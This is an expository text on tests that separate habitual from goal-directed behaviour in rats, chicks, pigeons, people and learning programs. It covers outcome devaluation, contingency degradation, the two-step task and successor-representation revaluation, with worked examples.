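Balleine and colleagues suspected that the position of the action mattered. In their experiment, 16 rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Straight after the session with sugar, half the rats got an injection that made them ill. The other half got the same injection six hours later, which doesn't devalue the sugar. In a test without sugar, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but not the first. In a further experiment, all the rats acquired an aversion to the sugar, and half of them then tasted it again. Tasting it again reduced the first action and had no effect on the second. The researchers conclude that the action nearest the food depends partly on a Pavlovian process, in which cues for the food directly encourage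 or discourage approach, while the earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned by tasting the food.

These findings change how to interpret the earlier experiment in which sated rats kept pressing a lever but mostly stopped pulling the chain that came after it. Drummond and Niv took the lever pressing to be a habit. But when the experimenters let sated rats eat the pellets again before the test, the rats pressed the lever less too. Eating pellets away from the lever shouldn't affect a habit, so the rats that kept pressing were probably goal-directed but hadn't learned that pellets are worth less on a full stomach.

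The remedy is to let the agent experience the devalued outcome in its new state, separately from the action, before the test begins. If the agent performs a sequence of actions, it is also worth scoring each one separately, because a drop in the final action alone is weaker evidence of planning than a drop in the first.

### A planner that infers a new situation

Even an agent that has learned about the new value may not apply it at the lever. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) showed this in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* with a simulated rat that had no model-free component and always chose by working out what each action would lead to. The rat sorted its experiences into situations and kept a separate model of what leads to what in each one.

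The simulated rat had either 30 or 60 trials of pressing a lever for pellets. Next, eating pellets made it ill, and then it had a lever test and a consumption test. After 30 training trials, it usually treated the illness as a change in the familiar situation, so it updated its model and pressed less. After 60, the long run of good pellets made the illness far more surprising, and the rat more often concluded that it was in a new situation. It therefore left its old model unchanged. At the lever, that model still predicted that pellets would be good, so the rat kept pressing about as much as simulated rats whose food had never been followed by illness.

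In the consumption test, the simulated rat refused the pellets after both the shorter and the longer training. The test resembled the illness phase because no lever was present, so the rat used the model in which pellets were bad. Its behaviour matched all the usual evidence for habit, including the effect of extra training and the evidence in the consumption test that the pellets had been devalued.

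Garrett and colleagues cite a similar result in real rats from Mark Bouton's group. The rats learned to press a lever in one chamber and became ill in a different place. Afterwards they refused the food, even in the original chamber, but their pressing didn't fall. A standard consumption test therefore can't establish that the rat has access to the food's new value when it faces the lever.

A simulation shows only that this explanation could work, and Garrett and colleagues expect that real brains also use simpler shortcuts. They say their account fits less well when the experimenter devalues food by feeding, because being full is part of the situation and should discourage pressing anyway. So if an agent ignores both kinds of devaluation, it is less likely that it simply misjudged the situation. The experimenter can also make the devaluation phase as similar to the test as possible, for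 example by running it in the training chamber with the lever removed.

### Does long training produce habits?

The idea that practice turns actions into habits rests largely on an experiment that Christopher Adams published in 1982. As Dezfouli and colleagues summarise it, rats pressed less after devaluation if about 250 presses had earned food in training, but not if about 500 had. Rescorla and Colwill's *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (1985) reported the opposite result. Watson and colleagues count this work among the evidence that habits don't emerge when rats learn two actions for two outcomes.

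Dickinson argues that habits form when an animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it responds and how much reward it gets, so the amount of practice may not itself be the cause. A highly practised rat presses at a steady rate and no longer finds out what happens when it presses less. In support, he notes that even brief training can produce habits if the schedule makes reward depend only weakly on the rate of pressing. A rat with two actions keeps switching between them, which would let it keep noticing what each one brings.

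Dezfouli and colleagues explain the same contrast with their theory that practised actions fuse into sequences. A rat with one lever always goes from the lever to the food tray and back to the lever, so these movements can become a single unit. A rat with two levers may go to either one after eating, which prevents the unit from forming. The two explanations are hard to separate with ordinary training, because adding a second action changes both the order of the rat's movements and its experience of reward.

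The evidence from people is no clearer. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that all five of their attempts to induce habits in the laboratory had failed. Watson and colleagues cite this as evidence that extended training doesn't reliably produce habits in people. They also suggest that a real habit might not show up in such a test because participants may notice that something has changed since training and start paying attention to what they are doing.

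A later study by Pool and colleagues (2021), which Watson and colleagues describe, suggests that group averages may be part of the problem. About a third of the participants responded much more for the food that was still valuable, and about two thirds responded almost equally for both foods. The group average still showed a significant effect of devaluation, so the group would have counted as goal-directed under the standard analysis. If, for example, a third of the people scored 0.6 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.2, a score that no one had. In the same study, people who reported more worry and discontent became insensitive to devaluation sooner, although Watson and colleagues call these findings largely exploratory.

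None of this refutes the distinction between habits and goal-directed actions. Watson and colleagues describe experiments in which disabling the middle part of the dorsal striatum made rats respond habitually, and disabling the outer part made habitual rats goal-directed again. But an experimenter can't assume that an agent has a habit just because it has had a lot of practice. If every agent passes the test after long training, the training may have failed to produce habits, or the test may be unable to detect them. To find out which, the experimenter needs to run the same test on an agent whose control is known to be habitual, such as a rat with the middle part of its dorsal striatum disabled or a program that only looks up stored action values.

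## Running a contingency-degradation test, and the argument to belief and desire

A devaluation test changes how much the rat values the food pellets without changing their connection with the lever. A contingency-degradation test changes that connection instead. The rat still wants pellets, but they now arrive just as often when it doesn't press the lever.

### Measuring whether an action makes a difference

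*Contingency* is the probability of the outcome given the action minus its probability without the action:

ΔP = P(O|A) − P(O|∼A)

Contingency is P(O|A) − P(O|∼A), where O is the outcome, A is the action and ∼A is its absence. To apply this to a lever, the experimenter has to decide what counts as one occasion of not pressing, and a common solution is to divide the session into seconds. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, which gives typical numbers, the first press in any second had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet, and during degradation each second without a press had the same chance. The free pellets therefore lower the contingency from 0.05 − 0 = 0.05 to 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.

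Suppose a rat presses in 20 of the 60 seconds in a minute. Before degradation it gets one pellet a minute on average. Afterwards it still gets one from the 20 seconds with a press, plus two from the 40 seconds without, which makes three. But it would also get three if it never touched the lever. In general, if the rat presses in n seconds and q is the chance of a free pellet in each of the others,

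pellets per minute = 0.05n + q(60 − n) = 60q + n(0.05 − q)

Each extra second of pressing thus adds 0.05 − q pellets, which equals ΔP. At q = 0.05 it adds nothing, and at q = 0.10 it reduces the rat's total by 0.05 pellets.

The test is informative because food still follows a press as often as before. On Thorndike's view, food strengthens whatever response came just before it. B. F. Skinner used this principle to explain why nearly every pigeon in an experiment developed some stereotyped behaviour when given five seconds' access to food every 15 seconds, whatever it did (recounted in Staddon and Simmelhag, 1971). He argued that the food happened to arrive while the bird was doing something, so the bird did it more, and the next food was then likelier to coincide with the same behaviour. By this reasoning, a rat should keep pressing the lever after the contingency is degraded. If it presses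 less, it must somehow be sensitive to what happens when it doesn't press.

When the contingency is zero, pressing is pointless but not harmful. A rat still has a reason to stop, because pressing takes effort. A program whose actions carry no penalty would make no mistake by pressing forever, so an experimenter should add a small penalty for each action or make the contingency negative.

### Hammond's rats

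Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, introduced the method of setting the probabilities of reward with and without a press second by second. Before this, those probabilities had tended to shift with the animal's rate of pressing. Under Hammond's method, both stay where the experimenter sets them, however fast the rat presses.

Hammond trained 57 rats to press a lever for water, starting with a positive contingency and then changing it. The rats pressed less when the contingency fell to zero or became negative. The decline at zero contingency can't be ordinary extinction, in which an animal stops responding because its response no longer earns anything. As Hammond points out, the probability of water given a press hadn't changed.

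Some later versions of the test lose this advantage. In *Bidirectional coordination of actions and habits by TrkB in mice*, mice poked their noses into an opening for pellets, and about every second poke produced one. The next day pellets arrived at the same rate, but poking had no programmed effect. The researchers counted a mouse as goal-directed if it poked less on the second day. But a mouse that only kept a running score for poking would also poke less, because most of its pokes now brought no pellet. Hammond avoided this ambiguity by keeping the chance of reward after the action constant.

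### Other reasons to stop pressing

Besides changing the contingency, free food fills the animal up and interrupts pressing while the animal eats. It may also draw the animal into other activities, as it did with Skinner's pigeons, leaving less time for the lever. Any of these effects could reduce pressing in a rat that doesn't know what the lever does.

The standard control uses a second food. In *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior*, rats pressed one lever for chocolate pellets and another for grain pellets, in separate sessions. In each second without a press, there was a 5% chance of a free pellet, and each rat's free pellets were the same kind in every session. For half the rats they were chocolate, so these rats could get chocolate without pressing but still had to press for grain. The free food was equally frequent in both sessions, so fullness and time spent eating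 should affect both levers about equally. *Controlling one's world* describes a version for monkeys that uses two juices and a touchscreen.

This control can also show whether a rat has learned which food each lever produces. If we count pellets of either kind, both levers have a contingency of zero, because a pellet is as likely to arrive in a second without a press as in a second with one. The levers differ only when we count each food separately. Pressing the grain lever raises the chance of grain from 0 to 0.05, while pressing the chocolate lever doesn't change the chance of chocolate. A rat that didn't distinguish between the foods would have no reason to treat the levers differently. If a rat stops pressing the chocolate lever but keeps pressing the grain lever, it has probably learned which food each one produces.

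But pressing the grain lever gets the rat a different food, not more food overall, so the rat must want grain as well as chocolate. An artificial agent that receives one point for either pellet has no such preference, and might abandon both levers even if it knew exactly what each one did. To use this control, the experimenter would have to give the agent a separate need for each outcome, for instance by requiring it to collect some of both.

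### When the two tests disagree

Balleine and Dezfouli's definition of goal-directed action, like the one in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, requires an agent to pass both tests. But the two tests can give different results for the same agent, partly because the agent can learn at different times in each.

In a devaluation test, the experimenter withholds all outcomes so that the agent can't learn from the test itself. A degradation test can't do this while the contingency is changing, because the agent finds out about the free food by getting it. A model-free learner can therefore pass by trial and error, without representing what pressing causes. Suppose there is one lever, the agent keeps one score for pressing and another for waiting, and each press takes effort equivalent to losing a hundredth of a pellet. The pressing score settles at 0.05 − 0.01, or 0.04,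 and the waiting score at 0. When the free pellets start, the pressing score stays the same, but the waiting score climbs towards 0.05. With the learning rate α at 0.1, the waiting score on average passes 0.04 after about 16 seconds of waiting, and from then on the agent prefers to wait.

*Adolescent cocaine self-administration induces habit behavior in adulthood* describes a partial remedy in which mice, after the degradation sessions, had ten minutes to choose between the two responses without receiving food. This prevents new learning from food during the final test, but any scores that changed in the earlier sessions would still influence the choice. A test for an artificial agent could follow the logic of devaluation more closely by delivering the free food while the lever is absent, then returning the lever and withholding all food. A planner could combine what it learned in the two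 phases. But it might also treat them as different situations, like the simulated rat of Garrett and colleagues, so a failure would not necessarily show that the agent cannot plan.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. A planner that presses nearly every second has almost no experience of waiting, so it may never discover that food comes without pressing. It would then keep pressing after the contingency is degraded, but still stop at once if the food became worthless. The table shows the expected behavior of four kinds of agent, assuming a single lever and a small penalty for pressing.

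| Agent | Food devalued, outcomes withheld | Free food added, outcomes delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a score for pressing and one for waiting | keeps pressing | stops after enough waiting |
| Plans, and has registered both changes | stops | stops |
| Plans, but hasn't learned the food's new value | keeps pressing | stops |
| Plans, but rarely waits long enough to notice free food | stops | keeps pressing |

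The first and third agents behave alike, although only one of them plans. An experimenter could distinguish them by letting both taste the food in its new state and repeating the devaluation test, since only the planner should then stop.

An agent's behavior can also fail to match what it knows about a contingency. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* measured both people's responding and how strong they perceived the contingency to be, and found that the two dissociated in the disorder. So even if an agent correctly reports that its action no longer affects the outcome, we still need to observe whether it stops.

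### When acting cancels the food

An *omission schedule* is a stricter test, because the outcome comes only if the agent refrains from acting. If food has a 5% chance of arriving in each second without a press and never follows a press, the contingency is 0 − 0.05, or −0.05. An agent that keeps pressing therefore gets less food than one that stops.

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, arranged something similar in a straight runway for 40 hungry chicks that had already learned to eat from a food cup. For 20 of them, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so it retreated faster than the chick approached and caught up with the chick if it walked away. For the other 20, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking further than usual.

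For half the chicks in each group, only the cup moved, and for the other half, everything the chick could see moved with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial.

| What moved | Successful trials, cup moving twice as far | Successful trials, cup moving half as far |
|---|---|---|
| only the cup | 35% | 99% |
| everything the chick could see | 22% | 94% |

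The chicks in the first column kept chasing their food, which drove it away. When Hershberger switched the machinery off, all four groups reached the cup on at least 96% of trials, so the unsuccessful chicks were neither weak nor uninterested in food.

One chick found a way round the problem. It faced the side wall with its head up and sidestepped until a piece of glitter tape above the cup was straight in front of it, then lowered its head and ate. It failed on only 6 of its last 60 trials. If it lowered its head too early, it saw the cup and chased it away, as the other chicks did. Most of the chicks for which only the cup moved also learned to walk to a piece of tape that marked the meeting point, but as they improved, they began to turn towards the cup too soon, and their performance got worse.

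It isn't obvious what the chicks lacked. A driver reversing a trailer for the first time may know that the wheel has to go the "wrong" way and still turn it the usual way. Hershberger also explains the chicks' failure as a problem of steering. He thinks a chick intends to make the cup loom larger, and its legs automatically do what would normally achieve this. When the machinery reverses the effect of walking, this automatic correction increases the error. On this account, the chick has an intention but can't choose the movements that would fulfil it.

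A pigeon that only has to refrain from pecking doesn't face this difficulty. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had come to peck at a small visual stimulus reliably followed by food. They then introduced an omission schedule, under which a peck cancelled the food. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got no food. Because the stimulus no longer predicted food, the pigeon eventually stopped pecking. Food then followed the stimulus again, and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say such cycles often continue indefinitely.

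The pigeon kept learning whether the stimulus predicted food, and its pecking rose and fell accordingly. But it apparently never learned that the food depended on whether it pecked, because whenever it got food for not pecking, the food made it peck again.

### Belief and desire as two criteria

Heyes and Dickinson had earlier used evidence of this kind to decide when an animal's behaviour deserves an *intentional* explanation, meaning one that cites states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires. There was some pressure to use such explanations freely. In the 1980s the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the ethologist Donald Griffin were encouraging students of animal behaviour to use intentional language more widely, as Heyes (1987) recounts in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*. In *The Intentionality of Animal Action*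 (1990), Heyes and Dickinson asked for experimental evidence first. Their argument can be reconstructed in four premises:

1. To explain an action by a belief and a desire is to claim that the action is rational given what the agent believes and wants. If a rat presses because it believes that pressing causes access to food, and it wants food, then pressing is the rational thing for it to do.
2. If the belief is producing the action, then changing whether the action causes the outcome should change the action, provided that the agent's belief changes too.
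3. If the desire is producing the action, then changing how much the agent wants the outcome should change the action.
4. Behaviour with some other cause can look just as rational as long as neither of these things changes.

We have grounds for explaining an action by belief and desire only if experiments show that the action is sensitive to both its relation to the outcome and the outcome's value. Degradation and omission test the first criterion, and devaluation tests the second.

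Given premise 4, watching an animal isn't enough to establish what it believes. A chick in an ordinary runway walks straight to its food, but the behavior of chicks in the reversed runway is a reason to doubt that it believes walking will get it there.

Premise 1 needs the word "rational" because a belief can cause an action without being a reason for it. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, imagines a manager, Richard, who wants a subordinate to think well of him and shows her favouritism because he believes she is rich. But Richard also believes that favouritism doesn't impress rich people. His belief that she is rich therefore helps to cause the favouritism even though, given what else he believes, it counts against showing it.

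### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff criticised this argument in 1995, and Heyes and Dickinson replied in the same issue of *Mind & Language*. One objection was that no single experiment is decisive, because a belief attribution can't be tested by itself. If an animal fails a test, a defender can always keep the attribution and revise a background assumption instead.

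Heyes and Dickinson agree with the logic and say they had always emphasised the practical value of their criteria. Their example of a misleading result is Dickinson and Dawson's experiment with rats that went from hunger to thirst. But they think the greater danger is attributing purposes too readily. People find it natural to do this even with a sunflower that turns towards the light, and such explanations are very hard to dislodge. Someone who believes that animals really have beliefs must therefore be able to specify when this kind of explanation would be wrong.

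This seems right, as long as the defender has to support each revised assumption separately. If the thirsty rats hadn't learned the outcomes' new value, then letting them taste both outcomes while thirsty should have restored the expected behaviour, and it did. If the defender could use excuses that can't be tested in this way, no evidence could count against the attribution.

Allen and Bekoff also objected that the tests take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Ethologists prefer to study animals in conditions close to those in which their abilities evolved, as Bekoff and Allen (1997) explain in *Cognitive Ethology*. No wild chick encounters food that moves away at twice the chick's own speed, so a chick's failure in the test might be poor evidence of how chicks get food elsewhere.

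Heyes and Dickinson reply that the two kinds of explanation are hardest to tell apart in natural conditions. If evolution has fitted an animal's reflexes to its surroundings, they will look rational there. Only a situation where actions have unusual consequences can show whether the animal itself is responding to those consequences. The same reasoning applies to a trained program, whose habits will suit the environment it trained in.

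Hershberger's controls provide some further support. They also faced a food cup that moved unnaturally, yet they succeeded on nearly every trial, so strangeness alone can't have been the problem. But the reversed runway did disrupt the chicks' steering, so the ecological objection still has some force there. It has less force against lever pressing, where an agent can pass by pressing less.

Allen and Bekoff raised a more specific objection. The chicks reached the food on roughly 30% of trials, which might be often enough to sustain a belief that approaching causes access to food. A chick acting on this mistaken belief would still be behaving rationally. Heyes and Dickinson reply with evidence from the pigeon. If occasional success after pecking sustained the belief, pecking should recover when it is rewarded, but it recovered when the pigeon was rewarded for not pecking. This is a strong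 answer for the pigeon, but it doesn't necessarily apply to the chicks. Many of them first improved and then got worse, which Hershberger attributes to a conflict between heading for the tape and heading for the cup.

The two sides also disagreed about whether behaviour that fails both tests could still be evidence of a mental state. Allen and Bekoff held that states such as a predator's "search image" or a bee's "cognitive map" need not guide behaviour through practical reasoning. Heyes and Dickinson accepted that beliefs and desires may cause responses that have no rational connection with their content, but asked how anyone could distinguish these from responses that no belief caused. We could at least ask Richard what he thinks about rich people, but if we can't question an animal, we can only infer its beliefs from actions that make sense given those beliefs.

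Allen's own *Intentionality* (2001) argues against treating any such criterion as a definition. He draws a comparison with early chemistry, when investigators identified gold by its colour, density and hardness. These properties helped them sort samples, but defining gold by them would have prejudged what gold was before anyone understood atomic structure. The two criteria likewise work better as evidence that later findings could outweigh.

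Even an action that clearly meets both criteria may involve very little reflection. Butterfill's example is a person who sees that the last bus is about to leave and starts running. The runner may not know afterwards whether they ran to reach the stop in time or to make the driver notice and wait. The running was purposive, and one of these considerations may well have explained it, but the runner wasn't aware of it as a reason. Butterfill thinks that rats act purposively without ever being aware of reasons as reasons. If so, an agent can meet Heyes and Dickinson's criteria without being able to consider whether its reasons are good, something Gibbard's planners at least sometimes do.

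## Telling planning from stored values: the two-step task and revaluation

Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria do not specify how an agent works out its response. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that habit is model-free control and goal-directed action is model-based control. Most later work starts from this proposal.

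### Caching and tree search

To get a pellet, a rat has to press the lever and then put its head into the food tray. A model-free rat stores a score for each action in each state, and after every action it updates the score:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the state that follows. max Q(s′,a′) is the highest score the rat has stored for any action in s′. As before, α is the learning rate and γ the discount factor. The bracketed term is the prediction error, extended to actions whose reward comes only later.

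Suppose all scores start at 0, α is 0.1 and there is no discounting. The first pellet raises the score for entering the tray to 0.1. The lever's score stays at 0, because the next state still had a score of 0 when the rat pressed. On the second round the lever's score rises to 0.01 and the tray's to 0.19. The value of the food reaches the earlier action only gradually.

A model-based rat instead computes

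Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

where T(s′|s,a) is the rat's estimate of the probability that a leads from s to s′, R(s′) is what reaching s′ is worth now, and Σ adds up the results for all the states that might follow. Although the formulas look alike, this rat doesn't look up a score for the next state. It applies the same formula there, and again at the state after that, until the sequence ends. Daw, Niv and Dayan call this tree search, because the possible futures branch, and they call storing scores caching.

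Daw, Niv and Dayan also wanted to explain why an animal would have both systems. They simulated an agent that ran the two side by side, tracked the uncertainty of each estimate, and used the more certain one. Early in training, the estimates from search were more certain, because one new experience immediately affects the computed value of every action that leads to it. Later, the cached estimate became more certain for the lever press, since each further step of search added some error. Search remained more certain for entering the tray, which is one step closer to the food. It also remained more certain for both actions when the agent had two levers to learn about, because the agent then had less data about each.

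This is another explanation, alongside Dickinson's and Dezfouli's, of why long training seems to produce habits in rats with one action but not in rats with two. The simulation doesn't show that it is the right one. The researchers assumed that search is error-prone and that the world may change, and they aimed to reproduce the pattern of the rat results, not the exact numbers. But their account makes a surprising prediction about incentive learning. They propose that tasting a food in its new state makes the search system more certain, which lets it take control. If so, animals whose caching system has been disabled shouldn't need the taste, whereas on the standard account they should.

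A program can also mix the two methods by searching a few steps ahead and using stored values for whatever lies beyond, which Daw, Niv and Dayan describe as commonplace in reinforcement learning. Such a program would respond to a changed outcome two steps away but might ignore the same change ten steps away. The result of a devaluation test can therefore depend on how far the outcome is from the choice.

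### The two-step task

Devaluation gives an experimenter one informative change per agent. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task, which changes values a little on every trial, so each trial provides some evidence about how the person is choosing.

Seventeen adults chose between two Tibetan characters on a screen. One character led to the first of two coloured screens 70% of the time and to the second 30% of the time, and the other character did the reverse. On the coloured screen they chose again between two characters, and this choice either won money or didn't. The chance of winning drifted slowly between 25% and 75% for each of the four final characters, so participants had to keep learning. The probabilities linking the first choice to the coloured screens never changed.

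Call the first two options left and right, and suppose that left usually leads to a yellow screen and right to a green one. If yellow is currently worth 0.8 and green 0.2 (a wider gap than the real task allowed), a model-based learner computes

left = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

right = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

and prefers left.

Now suppose this learner chooses left, lands on green (the less common result), and wins. With a learning rate of 0.2, green's value rises from 0.2 to 0.36. This raises left's value to about 0.67 and right's to about 0.49. Right gains more than twice as much because it leads to green more often, so the win makes the learner less inclined to choose left again.

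The effect is easier to see when both screens start at 0.5, because a single trial can then change the choice. The table gives the values of left and right after the learner has chosen left once, assuming one option per coloured screen.

| After choosing left | Model-free: left, right | Model-based: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| yellow (usual), win | 0.60, 0.50: repeats | 0.57, 0.53: repeats |
| yellow (usual), no win | 0.40, 0.50: switches | 0.43, 0.47: switches |
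| green (rare), win | 0.60, 0.50: repeats | 0.53, 0.57: switches |
| green (rare), no win | 0.40, 0.50: switches | 0.47, 0.43: repeats |

Only trials with a rare transition distinguish the two learners. The model-free learner credits the left option with the win, whichever screen followed, whereas the model-based learner credits the green screen and then works out which option is most likely to lead back to it.

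The model-free column assumes that the final reward acts directly on the first choice. Under the update formula above, the first choice would instead get credit for the stored value of the coloured screen it reached. Daw and colleagues allowed for both and used a parameter, λ, to set the balance. Only the final reward counts at λ = 1, and only the screen's stored value counts at λ = 0. The median λ among their participants was 0.57.

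To analyse real choices, an experimenter computes how often the agent repeats its first choice after each of the four kinds of trial: a win or a loss, following a usual or a rare transition. A hypothetical model-free agent might repeat 80% of the time after a win and 60% after a loss, whatever the transition. Winning then raises its repeat rate by 20 percentage points after both kinds of transition. A hypothetical planner might repeat 80% of the time after a usual win and 60% after a usual loss, but 60% after a rare win and 80% after a rare loss. Winning then raises its repeat rate by 20 points after usual transitions and lowers it by 20 after rare ones. The average of the two effects measures the model-free influence, and the difference between them measures the model-based influence. The model-free agent scores 20 on the first measure and 0 on the second, while the planner scores 0 and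 40.

People used both methods in the experiment by Daw and colleagues. Winning made them more likely to repeat a choice overall, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been usual or rare. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based, though individuals varied a good deal.

They also scanned the participants' brains, expecting to find purely model-free prediction errors in the ventral striatum, which earlier studies had linked with model-free learning. The signal there also reflected model-based predictions, more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based. One explanation the researchers consider is that the brain uses a model to train its stored action tendencies. A system trained this way would memorise the actions a planner would choose and could carry them out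 later without planning.

This is a real possibility for an artificial agent, and the task can't exclude it. Daw and colleagues cite an algorithm called Dyna, which uses a model of the world to generate imaginary experiences and trains a model-free learner on them. When the agent chooses an action, it only looks up a score. Whether this counts as planning depends on whether planning has to happen when the agent acts.

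A low model-based score can also mislead, because an agent that can plan may not do so when planning barely increases its reward. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, which uses data from several versions of the task, notes that people had little incentive to be model-based in the original version and that a newer version rewards it more. Experimenters testing a trained program should therefore use a version in which planning clearly increases reward.

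### Does the task measure the same thing as devaluation?

Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, gave the same people both the two-step task and a revaluation test. In their first experiment, 90 participants recruited online alternated between two versions of the two-step task, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, participants learned that their container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour were worthless. They then made choices without seeing the results, as in extinction tests with rats. A sensible participant would save the cent by no longer responding in the game with the worthless coins.

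Many participants stopped responding completely, and many others carried on exactly as before. Those who had looked more model-based during training were more likely to stop. The half of the group less sensitive to devaluation had shown no sign of model-based learning. In a consumption test, participants had four seconds to click on as many coins as they liked, and they collected an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. So most of those who carried on responding knew that those coins were worthless.

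In this design, the border of the screen showed which coin was at stake, so a participant could skip the whole game without using anything learned about its options. Gillan and colleagues closed this loophole in a second experiment with 95 people, using a single game in which one coloured screen gave gold coins and the other silver. Participants had to choose, and could avoid the worthless coins only by picking the option that usually led to the other screen. Before the devaluation, the researchers made the coins that would become worthless much easier to win, so most people came to prefer the option that usually led to them. Again, the more model-based learners were better at avoiding the worthless coins.

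This is good evidence for the model-based half of Daw, Niv and Dayan's proposal. The evidence for the model-free half is weaker, because the strength of a person's model-free learning did not predict whether they would ignore devaluation in either experiment. Gillan and colleagues warn against reading much into a null result, and suggest that the two kinds of learning may be opposite ends of a single scale that the model-based score measures better. They also allow that model-free learning may have nothing to do with forming habits.

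### The successor representation

Even if people with high model-based scores also pass devaluation tests, an agent can pass both kinds of test without searching through a model. It can use a *successor representation*, a stored prediction of which states will follow the present one, kept separate from what those states are worth. Peter Dayan introduced it in 1993, and *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) sets out the mathematics.

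For each state s, the agent stores a row of numbers. The entry M(s,x) is the number of visits to state x that the agent can expect after leaving s, with later visits counting for less. The value of s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s,x) R(x)

where R(x) is what state x is worth now and the sum runs over all states. There is no need to work through the steps in between. A person who knows that the number 12 bus ends at the harbour can judge whether to board it by how much they want to be at the harbour, without thinking about any of the stops.

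The agent can learn these entries by much the same trial and error as a model-free learner uses for its scores:

M(s,x) ← M(s,x) + α[1(s′=x) + γM(s′,x) − M(s,x)]

The term 1(s′=x) is 1 if the next state is x and 0 otherwise. The row for s changes only when the agent passes through s. If the harbour becomes unpleasant, the person at the bus stop can use the news at once, but if the bus company changes the route beyond the third stop, the person's stored prediction stays wrong until they have taken the bus again.

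*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that flexible choices that seem model-based may come from computations very similar to model-free ones. The two-step task can't distinguish a successor learner from a planner. A successor learner stores that left leads to yellow seven times in ten and to green three times in ten, multiplies these frequencies by the screens' current values, and adds the results. It gets 0.62 for left and 0.38 for right, as the planner does, and shows the same pattern of repeating and switching.

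### Swapping the rewards or swapping the paths

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, designed a test that does separate the two. It uses *revaluation*: changing rewards or transitions late in a task, away from the starting state, to see whether choices at the start adjust.

The agent first learns two paths of three states each:

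A₁ → A₂ → A₃, worth $10

B₁ → B₂ → B₃, worth $1

The agent should prefer to start at A₁. In the next phase, it begins every run at A₂ or B₂ and never sees A₁ or B₁. *Reward revaluation* swaps the two amounts, so A₃ is now worth $1 and B₃ $10. *Transition revaluation* keeps the amounts the same but swaps the last steps, so A₂ now leads to B₃ and B₂ to A₃. Either way, the path from B₁ now ends in $10. Finally, the agent chooses between A₁ and B₁.

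A model-free learner has stored values of $10 for A₁ and $1 for B₁. It has updated its values for the later states but hasn't returned to the start, so its values for A₁ and B₁ are unchanged and it wrongly chooses A₁ in both conditions.

A successor learner has stored that A₁ leads to A₃ and B₁ leads to B₃. If the rewards are swapped, it multiplies these predictions by the new rewards, calculates $1 for A₁ and $10 for B₁, and chooses B₁. If the transitions from the middle states to the final states are swapped instead, it still predicts that A₁ leads to A₃, which is worth $10, so it chooses A₁ and gets $1. It would choose correctly between the middle states, because it has been through those and updated its predictions for them.

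A planner combines the steps when it has to choose. In the second condition, it works out that A₁ leads to A₂, which now leads to B₃ and $1. It chooses B₁ in both conditions.

| Agent | Rewards swapped: A₁, B₁ | Last steps swapped: A₁, B₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free learner | $10, $1: chooses A₁ (wrong) | $10, $1: chooses A₁ (wrong) |
| Successor representation | $1, $10: chooses B₁ (right) | $10, $1: chooses A₁ (wrong) |
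| Model-based planner | $1, $10: chooses B₁ (right) | $1, $10: chooses B₁ (right) |

Outcome devaluation is a kind of reward revaluation because it changes the value of the final state but not the path to it. An agent can therefore pass a devaluation test without searching through a model. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, which uses the same design, notes that both kinds of revaluation have traditionally counted as measures of model-based learning.

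The distinction affects which news an agent can use. Drummond and Niv's model-free driver can't act on a report that the road ahead is closed. A driver with a successor representation can't either, but would stay at home on hearing that the friend at the other end was out. In terms of the earlier conditions, a change in this second driver's belief about the friend alters the action while a change in its belief about the road doesn't, even though both are equally relevant to whether the trip makes sense.

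In the first experiment by Momennejad and colleagues, 58 people watched sequences of pictures leading to different rewards and then rated which starting picture they preferred. They adjusted their preferences both when the rewards were swapped and when the transitions between pictures were swapped, but they adjusted more after the reward swap. They also took longer to answer after the transition swap.

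That difference may arise simply because people find it harder to learn new connections than new reward amounts. Momennejad and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, where participants chose their way through the rooms of a castle. They added a condition that changed only reward amounts, but in a way that a successor representation should still get wrong. Suppose the left room leads to a box with $5 or an empty one, and the right room to a box with $10. The agent learns to go right, and to pick the $5 box whenever it is in the left room. Then the empty box turns out to hold $20. A planner at the entrance now goes left, but a successor learner still goes right because it has stored that going left ends at the $5 box, where its own choices used to take it. People had about as much trouble in this condition as with changed connections, and more than with a plain reward swap, which difficulty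 in learning connections can't explain.

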